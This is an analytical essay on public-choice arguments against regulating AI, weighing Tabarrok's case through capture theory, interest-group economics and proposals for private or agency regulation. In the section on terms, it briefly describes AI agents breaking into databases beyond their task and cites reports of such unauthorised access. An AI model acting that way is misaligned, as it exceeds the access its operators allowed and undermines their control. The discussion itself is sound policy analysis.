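# Public-choice arguments against government regulation of AI

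## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Public-choice arguments against the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the incentives of the people who would write and enforce the rules. These people want to win elections and defend their budgets, the argument goes, so the rules will tend to serve those ends, whatever danger prompted them. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) makes the case most clearly in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He wrote the essay in April 2024 for his blog, Maximum Progress, and reposted it on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many readers think that advanced AI could kill everyone and want governments to prevent it. Tabarrok does not dispute the danger, but he disputes that it justifies government control.

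### Terms

Tabarrok sorts the dangers by who does the harm. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm, as when a thief has a model write the code for an attack on a hospital's network. Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system itself acts against human interests, as when an agent with a routine task breaks into a database that nobody asked it to enter. Such break-ins were mostly hypothetical in early 2024, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, now lists models' unauthorised access to external databases among the dangers that have become serious, documented concerns.

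Public choice theory uses economics to study how voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists behave, on the assumption that they respond to their own incentives. A public choice economist would explain a senator's vote for a sugar tariff by saying that sugar growers will remember the vote, while shoppers will hardly notice the price. The theory assumes that officials are about as self-interested as economists take shopkeepers to be, not that they are corrupt or worse than anyone else.

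Rent-seeking is spending effort to gain income through political favour instead of producing something. A taxi firm is rent-seeking if it pays lobbyists to keep ride-hailing apps out of a city instead of improving its own service. Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest shapes rules or their enforcement at the public's expense. If the city's licensing office starts turning newcomers away for the taxi firm's benefit, the firm has captured the office. This is classical capture, which adds or shapes rules to keep competitors out. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or blocks rules that would benefit the public. Tabarrok says almost nothing about corrosive capture, although it is an obvious worry with companies as rich as the big AI developers.

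Omission bias, a concept from psychology, is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. An official with this bias might refuse to license an AI system for cancer screening because it would miss ten tumours a year that doctors catch, even though it would catch ten that doctors miss. Tabarrok does not explain how the bias comes to affect statutes. Presumably officials either share it or expect voters to blame them more for harm from something they approved than for harm they failed to prevent.

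### The premises

Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. Officials serve their own incentives.
2. On misuse, governments will regulate AI as they regulate any technology, with some sensible rules and many costly ones, because of omission bias and pressure from small organised groups.
3. On misalignment, governments have little reason to act, since most of the harm would fall outside their borders and after their terms of office.
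4. Governments want AI for military and domestic power, and they will pursue it whatever they do to private developers.
5. The same incentives redirect safety advocacy even when it succeeds.

The conclusion is that government involvement worsens the most dangerous parts of AI and limits the benefits.

Tabarrok pictures a government as thousands of people who each pursue their own welfare under loose constraints. He expects such a government to be short-sighted, to compete violently with other governments, and to make transfers that help small groups less than they harm everyone else. Nobody can observe motives directly, so the test of this assumption is how well it predicts votes, spending and rules. Several readers on LessWrong thought he had overstated it. One of them, cousin_it, replied that if representatives followed only self-interest, they would simply obey the highest bidder and democracy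 would be pointless. That seems right as an objection to pure self-interest. The weaker premise that incentives matter a good deal is hard to deny, but the argument needs a stronger one, since officials could respond to incentives and still act on AI risk because they or their voters care about it.

The essay itself gives little evidence about misuse rules. Tabarrok names copyright holders, drivers' unions and professional lobbies as the groups that governments will protect. He then quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of a 2023 congressional hearing, where Senator Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news media and Senator Blackburn about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Most questions at hearings never turn into law, so lobbying records and the changes made to bills before they pass are much better evidence about organised groups. Psychologists' experiments provide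 evidence on omission bias, and the history of drugs, nuclear power and other regulated technologies gives some idea of the mix of good and bad rules to expect. Tabarrok thinks misuse rules would deprive the public of some of AI's benefits but would be far less dangerous than misaligned weapons.

Tabarrok's case on misalignment is an argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt foreigners and people not yet born, who don't vote in the next election. As precedents, he points out that governments borrow heavily at the expense of future taxpayers and spend billions on fossil fuel subsidies while ignoring a carbon tax. He also wrote that misalignment regulation was outside the "Overton window" (the range of policies that politicians will seriously discuss) for every government in the world.

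Later events have weakened that last claim. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that by September 2026 US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Some evidence against the claim existed even in 2024. David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the EA Forum, asked why a member of President Biden's cabinet had wanted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, in a top post at the government's AI safety institute if officials cared so little. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, wrote that it was considering misalignment as well as misuse, though he called the situation "contingent and precious".

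However, politicians can discuss a risk more easily than they can legislate against it, and the incentive story fits the record on legislation better. In the same month as the Senate draft, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on consumers' electricity costs. Voters at home face those costs during a politician's term, so Tabarrok would expect action on them. What governments enact, fund and enforce against catastrophic risk is therefore stronger evidence on this premise than what they debate. Opinion polls are also relevant, since politicians have a selfish reason to act if voters are already worried.

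As evidence that governments will use AI for military and domestic power, Tabarrok cited autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel and US military contracts with Palantir and Anduril. He expected predictive policing and propaganda to follow. His precedent is nuclear technology, where governments raced to build bombs while cracking down on civilian use. This premise alone doesn't support his conclusion, because armies will want AI whether or not anyone regulates private companies. He connects the two by arguing that civilian rules slow civilian uses, so the worst uses speed up relative to the rest.

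Mathers objected that regulating private developers and funding military AI are separate choices, so a state can leave the developers alone and still spend heavily on military AI. He added that companies do much of the basic science, so rules that slow frontier commercial development will also slow military AI, intentionally or not. The dispute depends on how much armed forces rely on commercial models and whether AI laws exempt them. Procurement records and the text of the laws can settle much of this.

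The essay's most original premise, that advocacy gets redirected, rests on two mechanisms. The first is that a law can outlive its purpose. Tabarrok treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as about the best that AI safety campaigners can hope for, and he says the environmental review law it won now delays solar and wind power. The second is that fear can end up serving other causes. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. The EA Forum user tlevin answered that one environmental law proves little. Showing that AI rules will backfire would require evidence that such failures are more common, or more like the AI case, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs,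 the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Comparisons across many laws would help test the premise, as would the legislative histories of the AI bills.

### Three claims that people run together

Most of the comments under the essay debated how much it had proved. In tlevin's view, Tabarrok had argued that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but the essay's title implied that advocates of particular AI rules do net harm. People often add a third claim, that no regulation at all would be better. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

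**Regulation will be bad by default.** This is a forecast about the rules governments produce when nobody makes a special effort to improve them, and many people who want AI regulation accept it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, was frustrated with Tabarrok's essay for this reason. He replied on LessWrong that advocates already know regulation often goes wrong, but want to try because they think the world is in even more danger without it. He said he had called regulatory capture the most likely outcome himself. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is also sceptical of AI regulation in general but still wants targeted rules against catastrophic risks.

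**Advocating a specific rule does net harm.** This claim compares the world with the campaign to the world without it, and other groups lobby in both. The EA Forum user Mjreard objected to it using the example of German energy policy. The people who pushed for public investment in solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, he argued, and they did not have to support restrictions on nuclear power to do it. On this view, safety advocates are an organised interest group competing with selfish ones, and if they don't take part, others will write the rules without them. Tabarrok conceded that this was fair but kept his worry about spillovers, which is that most advocacy relies on fear of AI and other people can use that fear to support bad policies.

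The severity of the spillover probably depends on the rule. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal was that companies should report their systems' internal capabilities to the public, and publish a document that explains what goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have and why anyone should believe it. He thought a plain pause on development would be harder to capture than a more nuanced rule, though he did not expect a pause to happen. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought rules strong enough to satisfy the most pessimistic advocates had a significant chance of causing catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse at alignment than companies. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* presents similar concerns in a set of very short stories, and its author strongly expects more than one of the dynamics in them to appear if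 heavy regulation passes. Such stories illustrate how a rule could backfire, but they are not evidence of how often rules do.

The claim that no regulation is better depends on what companies would do if left alone, and Tabarrok's essay says little about that. He grants that private incentives are "far from perfect" and that competition may push progress too fast. But he puts the burden of proof on supporters of regulation, who must give a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve companies' incentives. That is a reasonable demand, but failure to meet it is not evidence that the unregulated outcome is good. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that governments that tear down safety oversight to win an AI race end up sharing the danger they create. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes an intermediate position, that governments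 should avoid overregulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. A public choice theorist would ask what incentive officials have to build that capacity and then leave it unused.

Tabarrok's premises support fairly well the forecast that rules will be bad by default. His conclusion, that government involvement makes the worst of AI worse, is closer to the claim that no regulation is better, and it needs much more evidence than he offers.

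### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September. In late November Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A bipartisan House draft includes three years of federal pre-emption, under which national law overrides state laws on the same matter, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States have kept legislating despite President Trump's warning not to, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and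 Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The European Union's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and most other rules since August 2026. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

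## Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs in rules against misuse

Tabarrok expects rules against misuse to favour small organised groups, because they have far more reason to lobby than the public does. When a policy has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, each member of a small group gains a lot and each member of a large group loses a little, so it is mainly the small group that organises. Economists and political scientists developed this theory between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly by studying older industries such as trucking, oil and airlines.

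### Who has reason to lobby

In the 1950s the political scientist David Truman held that people who share an interest and suffer some deprivation form groups more or less spontaneously, as Walker (1983) recounts in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*. The economist Mancur Olson disagreed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group's lobbying succeeds, every member benefits, including those who gave nothing, so each has a reason to free-ride by letting others contribute. This incentive is strongest in large groups, where one contribution makes almost no difference.

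A member who cares only about money will lobby if

s × V × Δp > c

where V is the group's whole stake in the decision, s is the member's share of that stake, Δp is the change in the probability of success that the member's own effort brings about, and c is the cost of the effort.

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that a licensed lawyer must review all legal advice from AI systems. In this invented example, the rule would bring 1,000 law firms an extra $1 billion, or $1 million each, and cost 300 million consumers $2 billion, or just under $7 each, for a net loss of $1 billion. A firm should be willing to spend up to $10,000 to raise the chance of passage by one percentage point. Even a consumer who could decide the matter alone should spend no more than $7, and the time needed to read the bill is worth more than that to her. Most consumers will never hear of the rule. This is rational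 ignorance, a voter's choice not to learn about a policy because the effort would outweigh any gain.

The law firms also have a free-rider problem. Suppose a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of passage by 50 percentage points, which would be worth $500 million to the firms together. If they split the bill equally, each pays $1,000 and raises the chance by an average of 0.05 percentage points. That increase is worth only $500 to the firm that pays for it, so a selfish firm would not contribute. A giant firm with a tenth of the total gain would contribute, because its $1,000 would bring it an expected $50,000. A consumer who gave a dollar to an equally effective campaign against the rule would get back about 0.0003 cents.

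So even 1,000 firms may need some other way to stay organized. Olson thought many lobbies do this by selling useful services. For example, lawyers might join an association for training and contacts, and their dues would also pay for lobbying.

An obvious weakness of the condition is that people often act when they have nothing to gain. Millions vote, although one vote almost never changes a national result, and a parent angry about deepfakes may campaign for years without expecting any return. The theory is probably better at predicting who will have paid lobbyists than who will care. According to Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), Olson's lesson for anyone forecasting a policy is to weigh the interest groups on each side and not to look too much at opinion polls.

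### How an industry acquires a rule

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used the same reasoning to explain what governments do. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In return, the industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. If a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. He can't replace their support with that of the voters who oppose those favours, because most oppose each one only mildly and have little else in common.

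Stigler listed four things that industries seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (or in favour of complements), and price-fixing. He thought industries usually prefer control over entry to cash because new entrants would take a share of the cash. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. In AI, a rule that lawyers must review a chatbot's legal advice would restrict a substitute for lawyers, and requiring a licence to train large models would control entry.

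Stigler's evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than his conclusion. He studied the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to restrict this new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The findings on farmers and railways fit his theory well, but officials who were simply trying to protect the highways would also have set looser limits where roads were better.

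He then tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Across 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. The evidence on veterinarians, whose customers are easy to identify, fit the theory better. States with a lot of livestock licensed them later, presumably because farmers there had more reason to resist.

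Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. An anniversary essay in the magazine ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, beginning with the charge that he "overclaims". The article is now closely associated with regulatory capture, but it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it.

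### Why the largest group does not always lose

If small groups always won, regulators would let every organised industry charge whatever a monopolist would. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, published a model in 1976 that explains why they stop short of that. An official sets the price in an industry so as to win as much political support, M, as possible. Support falls as the price p rises, because consumers vote, and it rises with the industry's profit, π. At the official's best price,

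M_π × π′(p) = −M_p

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price would win through extra profit, and the right side is the support it would lose among consumers. As long as consumers have any votes to withdraw, the right side is positive, so profit must still be rising at the price the official picks. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising. The official therefore picks a lower price than a monopolist would, which gives the industry some of what it wants while leaving consumers some protection.

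*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law article that opposes most AI-specific legislation, quotes Peltzman's argument that as the group seeking a transfer grows, the group paying for it shrinks, and each payer has more at stake and fights harder. A $1 billion transfer costs about $3 each if 300 million consumers pay for it, and $200 million each if five AI developers do.

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, added the effect of waste. A policy's deadweight cost is the amount by which the losers' losses exceed the winners' gains, or $1 billion in the law firm example. Higher deadweight costs lead the losers to apply more political pressure and the winners to apply less, so other things being equal, less wasteful policies tend to survive. A rule that corrects an externality has an advantage because it can create more gains than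 losses. Becker concluded that competition for political favours produces both regulation that fixes market failures and regulation that rewards the powerful.

This is a serious challenge to Tabarrok's pessimism, but it depends on the losers being able to apply political pressure. If the lawyers' rule cost consumers $4 billion instead of $2 billion, each would lose about $13 instead of $7, and still hardly anyone would write to a senator. An organisation must already exist to turn the greater loss into greater pressure. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested Becker's theory with data on pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, as Olson and Becker would both expect, but the data did not support the idea that pressure from one group changes how much its opponents apply.

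The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the distribution of costs and benefits produces four kinds of politics. DeLong (1982) describes them in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*. The general examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the last column applies the typology to AI.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | General example | Possible AI misuse rule |
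|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Small group | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | Royalties from AI developers to news publishers |
| Small group | Public | Client politics | Rivers and harbours | Review of AI legal advice by lawyers |
| Public | Small group | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | A duty on developers to block help with cyberattacks |
| Public | Public | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare | Tax-funded police work against AI fraud |

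Stigler's theory is about client politics. Most proposals aimed at catastrophic misuse belong under entrepreneurial politics, where a few companies pay and everyone gains a little safety. Such rules sometimes pass, but usually only if a politician or campaigner makes the public care. The categories can also overlap. The lawyers' rule would reduce AI developers' sales as well as cost consumers money, so the lawyers would face an organised opponent.

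DeLong cites a good objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This uncertainty is common in AI. A developer that can't guess what its models will do in three years can't say much about what a liability rule will cost it either.

Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. He saw officials as defensive more often than power-hungry, since they write rules for remote contingencies out of fear of catastrophe or ridicule. A similar fear is behind Tabarrok's point about omission bias. Wilson also gave ideas a large role, and wrote that what an agency's executives learned in college a decade or two earlier would shape their choices. If he was right, an AI agency's choices would depend a good deal on whether its executives trained as lawyers, economists or computer scientists, and on what they came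 to believe about AI.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House body that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983), he writes that he was surprised to find that many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

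He concluded that regulators minimise their own costs rather than society's. For example, the government made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same result for much less money. A uniform rule leaves regulators fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. Companies want protection from competition and technological change, and a well-designed rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

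The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory takes its name from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that economists and lawyers later used the theory to explain things as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. A theory that fits so many cases may fit some of them too easily. A bootlegger who gains from a law has not necessarily caused it. To show that he did, one would have to show that the law would have failed, or looked different, without him.

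The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that fierce competition gives the developers a motive, citing a technical lead that has moved between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and a fall of roughly 80 per cent in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. Companies under that pressure might welcome rules that cost their smaller rivals more, but this evidence does not show that they have acted on that motive.

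The largest firms do not always gain the most from regulation. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Small firms had more political influence than their market share would suggest. In AI, a law that covers only frontier developers burdens the big companies and exempts most small ones. But rules that improve safety can also drive out small competitors. Peltzman's later examples, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), are the tests that the US requires for new drugs and the banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed or were sold.

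### Who will press an AI regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) uses public choice theory to argue against a central AI regulator. Dean Ball, who wrote the paper while a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, worries less about AI companies than about other industries and professions. He notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, however, belong to some of the most powerful interest groups in America, and AI directly threatens their incomes.

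A regulator with authority over general-purpose models would give all these groups a single place to apply pressure. They could ask it to slow development or make AI products less useful. For example, they could ask that a licensed human review AI outputs that compete with licensed professionals' work, an idea for which Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

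In the lobbying condition, a central regulator raises V because one decision could affect every AI product in the country, and lowers c because a group has to persuade only one office. This seems right, but the professions already lobby legislatures and their own licensing boards. Ball accepts that the problem will arise under any approach, and claims only that a central regulator makes it worse. Lobbying records can at least show whether the professions take more interest in AI rules than the developers do.

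People who share Ball's fears often want governments to leave developers alone and police only harmful uses, most of which are already illegal. Ball supports prosecuting people who use AI for fraud, but he thinks policing uses is not enough, for two reasons. The first is that these rules rarely just punish harm after it happens. Colorado's 2024 AI law and the EU's AI Act, for example, also make businesses assess risks in advance, and such paperwork can spread through the whole economy without making clear what responsible use looks like.

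His other reason is scale. If an AI agent can commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police have to pursue each one, while the developer may have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Stopping the frauds at the developer would often be cheaper, and Ball thinks it is unjust to leave the whole burden with taxpayers. Frontier developers are also few, so they are easier to supervise than millions of users.

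The argument is strong, and it comes from someone who shares much of Tabarrok's distrust of regulators. Its political drawback is that imposing a duty on a handful of developers gives each of them a very large incentive to fight that duty.

### Too much regulation or too little

The law firm example can also work in reverse. Imagine a rule that requires 1,000 AI companies to screen their customers for signs of fraud. It would cost the companies $1 billion and save the public $2 billion. Each company would lose $1 million, while each member of the public would gain less than $7. For the same reason as before, the companies lobby and the public doesn't, so the rule fails even though it would save more than it costs.

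The lawyers' success would be classical capture, and the AI companies' success would be corrosive capture. The theory predicts that organised groups will distort policy, but not whether the result will be too much regulation or too little. That depends on who is organised and how a particular rule affects them. An AI developer that expects a safety rule to cost it $50 million will support the rule if it expects to gain $80 million from shutting out rivals, and oppose it if it expects to gain only $20 million. Victims of misuse can be well organised too. Banks lose a lot of money to fraud and have many lobbyists, so some rules against misuse would have powerful supporters.

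Tabarrok and Dickinson both draw mostly on classical capture. Dickinson warns that large technology companies will use their expertise and lobbying budgets to shape rules that smaller rivals struggle to follow. But classical and corrosive capture can be hard to separate, as in Dickinson's own example. California's legislators rushed through a privacy law in 2018 because they feared voters would approve strong protections in a ballot initiative, and they relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists. If the law was milder than the initiative would have been, the industry's help looks more like corrosive capture.

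### The race between regulators and a growing industry

Callander gives the most developed argument that waiting to regulate AI is dangerous. With an established technology, he writes, the solution is simply to adopt the best rules before the industry becomes powerful. But nobody yet knows the best rules for AI. Society learns about many of the harms only when people use the technology, and that use also makes the industry grow. By the time officials know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

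Callander argues that an industry's political power depends on how many votes its workforce and suppliers hold, whether those voters live where the electoral system gives them more influence, how much the public sympathises with the industry, and how much money it has. These don't all grow in step with sales. An AI company could become very rich with few employees, which would give it a lot of money to offer politicians but few votes. Money can still bring considerable political influence, as with cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

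The race can also affect the technology. Companies that enter the market early gain political influence early, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, even if they have a better idea, so that nobody can use the standards against them.

This supports acting early and counts against Winter and Bullock's advice to hold back for now. Governments might lose the political power to regulate before they have built the capacity that Winter and Bullock want them to build. But Callander describes a race involving only one industry, and the professions Ball discusses were organised long before AI companies were. An early rule would face a weak AI lobby and strong lobbies of doctors and lawyers. Acting early therefore reduces the risk of corrosive capture by developers but may increase the risk of classical capture by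 the professions. Which risk is greater probably depends on the rule. Lawyers have little reason to care whether a developer tests its model for help with cyberattacks, so early action looks safer for rules on that kind of testing than for rules on professional advice.

### Crying capture

Firms that want no regulation can use capture theory to oppose a safety rule by saying that their larger rivals wrote it, which sounds much better than saying that the rule would be expensive. Some people call this reverse regulatory capture. Yandle's coalition then forms against regulation, with sincere believers in free markets as the Baptists and companies that want to avoid costs as the bootleggers. The theory can affect politics even if nobody acts in bad faith. DeLong thought it undeniable that acceptance of capture theory had greatly influenced the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s.

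A firm's warning about capture therefore deserves as much suspicion as a firm's call for regulation, though a particular charge of capture may still be true. A reader can check whether the firm held the same view before it had money at stake, and whether the rule's text burdens small competitors more. If the rule exempts them, the charge of classical capture is hard to sustain.

### Remedies for capture

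Stigler was impatient with critics who scolded regulators for serving an industry. He wrote that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. Ball and Callander both try to do something like this for AI.

Ball would end the government's monopoly on regulation. A public commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. Each regulator would set standards and audit its developers once a year. Developers that joined would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball took much of the idea from a paper on regulatory markets by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

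Developers might flock to the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its legal protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. If most of the leading developers joined the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission would come under great pressure not to do it. The regulators would also need staff who understand AI, many of whom would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff from industry. But politicians would appoint some of the commissioners, so interest groups could lobby over those appointments too.

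R Street prefers private arrangements with less government involvement. It argues that a private body that certified unsafe models would lose credibility and money, and it cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples. Credit-rating agencies are an awkward example because they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, while the issuing banks paid their fees. The argument also has a particular difficulty with misuse, because the victim of an AI-assisted fraud is often not a customer of the developer or certifier and so has no business to take elsewhere.

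Callander's first remedy is almost the opposite of Ball's. He wants the legislature to give one agency, preferably a new one, clear authority over AI, because overlapping agencies let companies and activists seek out the friendliest one. Independence would protect the agency from some political pressure, since a US Senate minority can block many attempts to change its powers. He asks readers to imagine the finance industry today if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after.

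But an agency that deals with one industry all day may come to serve it, as Callander acknowledges. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, allowed no new major carrier between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971. Such an agency can change, though. Yandle credited reformers inside government, including Alfred Kahn at the same board, with a real effect on deregulation. An agency can also fail because it lacks resources. Ball points to the US office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has lacked the money and computer systems to do its job despite support from both parties. An industry that wants weak enforcement may find it easier to lobby over a budget than to repeal a law.

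Callander's other remedy is to limit the kinds of market power that turn into political power. Regulation could separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts that have many jobs and a message the public likes. For example, it might bar companies that build large models from selling apps. Olson's reasoning supports this, since each firm would have a smaller share of the total stake and more reason to free-ride. Callander also hopes that the divided firms would reveal what they know about the technology while lobbying against one another. This hope is in tension with his earlier work with Li, which he cites, where more market competition made it harder for a policymaker to get information about harms from firms. The separated companies could also lobby together through a trade association whenever they agreed. And somebody would have to decide where to divide the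 industry, a decision the largest developers would lobby hardest to influence.

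## Why governments may neglect misalignment risk, and whether firms would do better

Tabarrok argues that governments may neglect misalignment risk because little of the harm would fall within a politician's own country and term of office. This would be true even if no company or profession lobbied politicians.

### Borders and terms

Suppose a country has 4 per cent of the world's people, about the share of the United States. Its leader has four years left in office, and the risk of catastrophe is the same in each of the next 20 years. If she cares only about harm to her own citizens during her own term, she counts

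0.04 × 4/20 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent of the expected harm. She would spend $1 billion on a safety measure only if it prevented at least $125 billion of harm worldwide.

This reasoning underlies Tabarrok's prediction that governments will ignore existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, though he gives no figures. The result depends heavily on timing. If half the risk falls within the leader's term, she counts 2 per cent, and if none does, she counts nothing. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have less reason than others to worry about leaders' short terms. Taken literally, the calculation also favours large countries whose rulers expect to stay for life.

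Real leaders probably look further ahead than this hypothetical one. Their parties want to win the election after next, and the leaders themselves would die in the worst catastrophes. Seth Herd pointed out in a LessWrong comment on the essay that at least some officials also care about their children and grandchildren.

Borders and terms also need different remedies, because a treaty could offset the effect of borders but would not lengthen a leader's term. If all countries agreed to share the cost of a safety measure, each would in effect be buying protection for the whole world, and the leader's figure would rise from 0.8 to 20 per cent.

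### The comparison with Kyoto

In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel compares the debate about advanced AI with the 1990s debate about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether and when the technology is feasible, whether the harm would be existential, moderate or benign, and whether policy can prevent it at a reasonable cost. He borrows these questions from a 1997 chapter by the institute's founder, Fred Smith. Governments can then choose prevention, such as bans and licences, or resilience, which means letting markets make society richer so that it can cope with a wider range of dangers.

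Broughel sets out eight combinations of answers. He favors resilience in four and leaves the other four open, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. That conclusion depends heavily on how he judged each combination. Even when the risk is existential and prevention is cheap, he leaves the choice open, because a pause might stop careful developers while North Korea or a terrorist group carried on. This could happen, but counting combinations doesn't show how likely it is, and wealth can't help a society recover if that society no longer exists. Broughel does accept that strict precaution can be sensible when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

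He adds that the US roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty. This is doubtful, because the target was 7 per cent below the 1990 level and US emissions in 2012 were still above that level.

Broughel asks whether a policy would work, not whether leaders have a reason to adopt it. The Kyoto Protocol supports Tabarrok fairly well on leaders' incentives. A country that stays out of a climate treaty gets the same climate as the countries that join, so it can free-ride just as Olson's firms do. An AI treaty might be easier, because few countries have frontier developers and a country that builds a dangerous system endangers itself. But governments may drop safeguards because they fear that a rival will dominate AI, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

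### A small share of an enormous harm

Even a small share of an enormous harm can be very large. A 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of 3.4 million lives. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the expected loss is $34 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year, even though it excludes foreigners and people not yet born.

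Short terms in office reduce this figure, but a leader who counts only the next four of the 20 years still faces 680,000 expected deaths, valued at $6.8 trillion. Road accidents kill about 164,000 Americans in four years, and governments regulate cars and roads in great detail.

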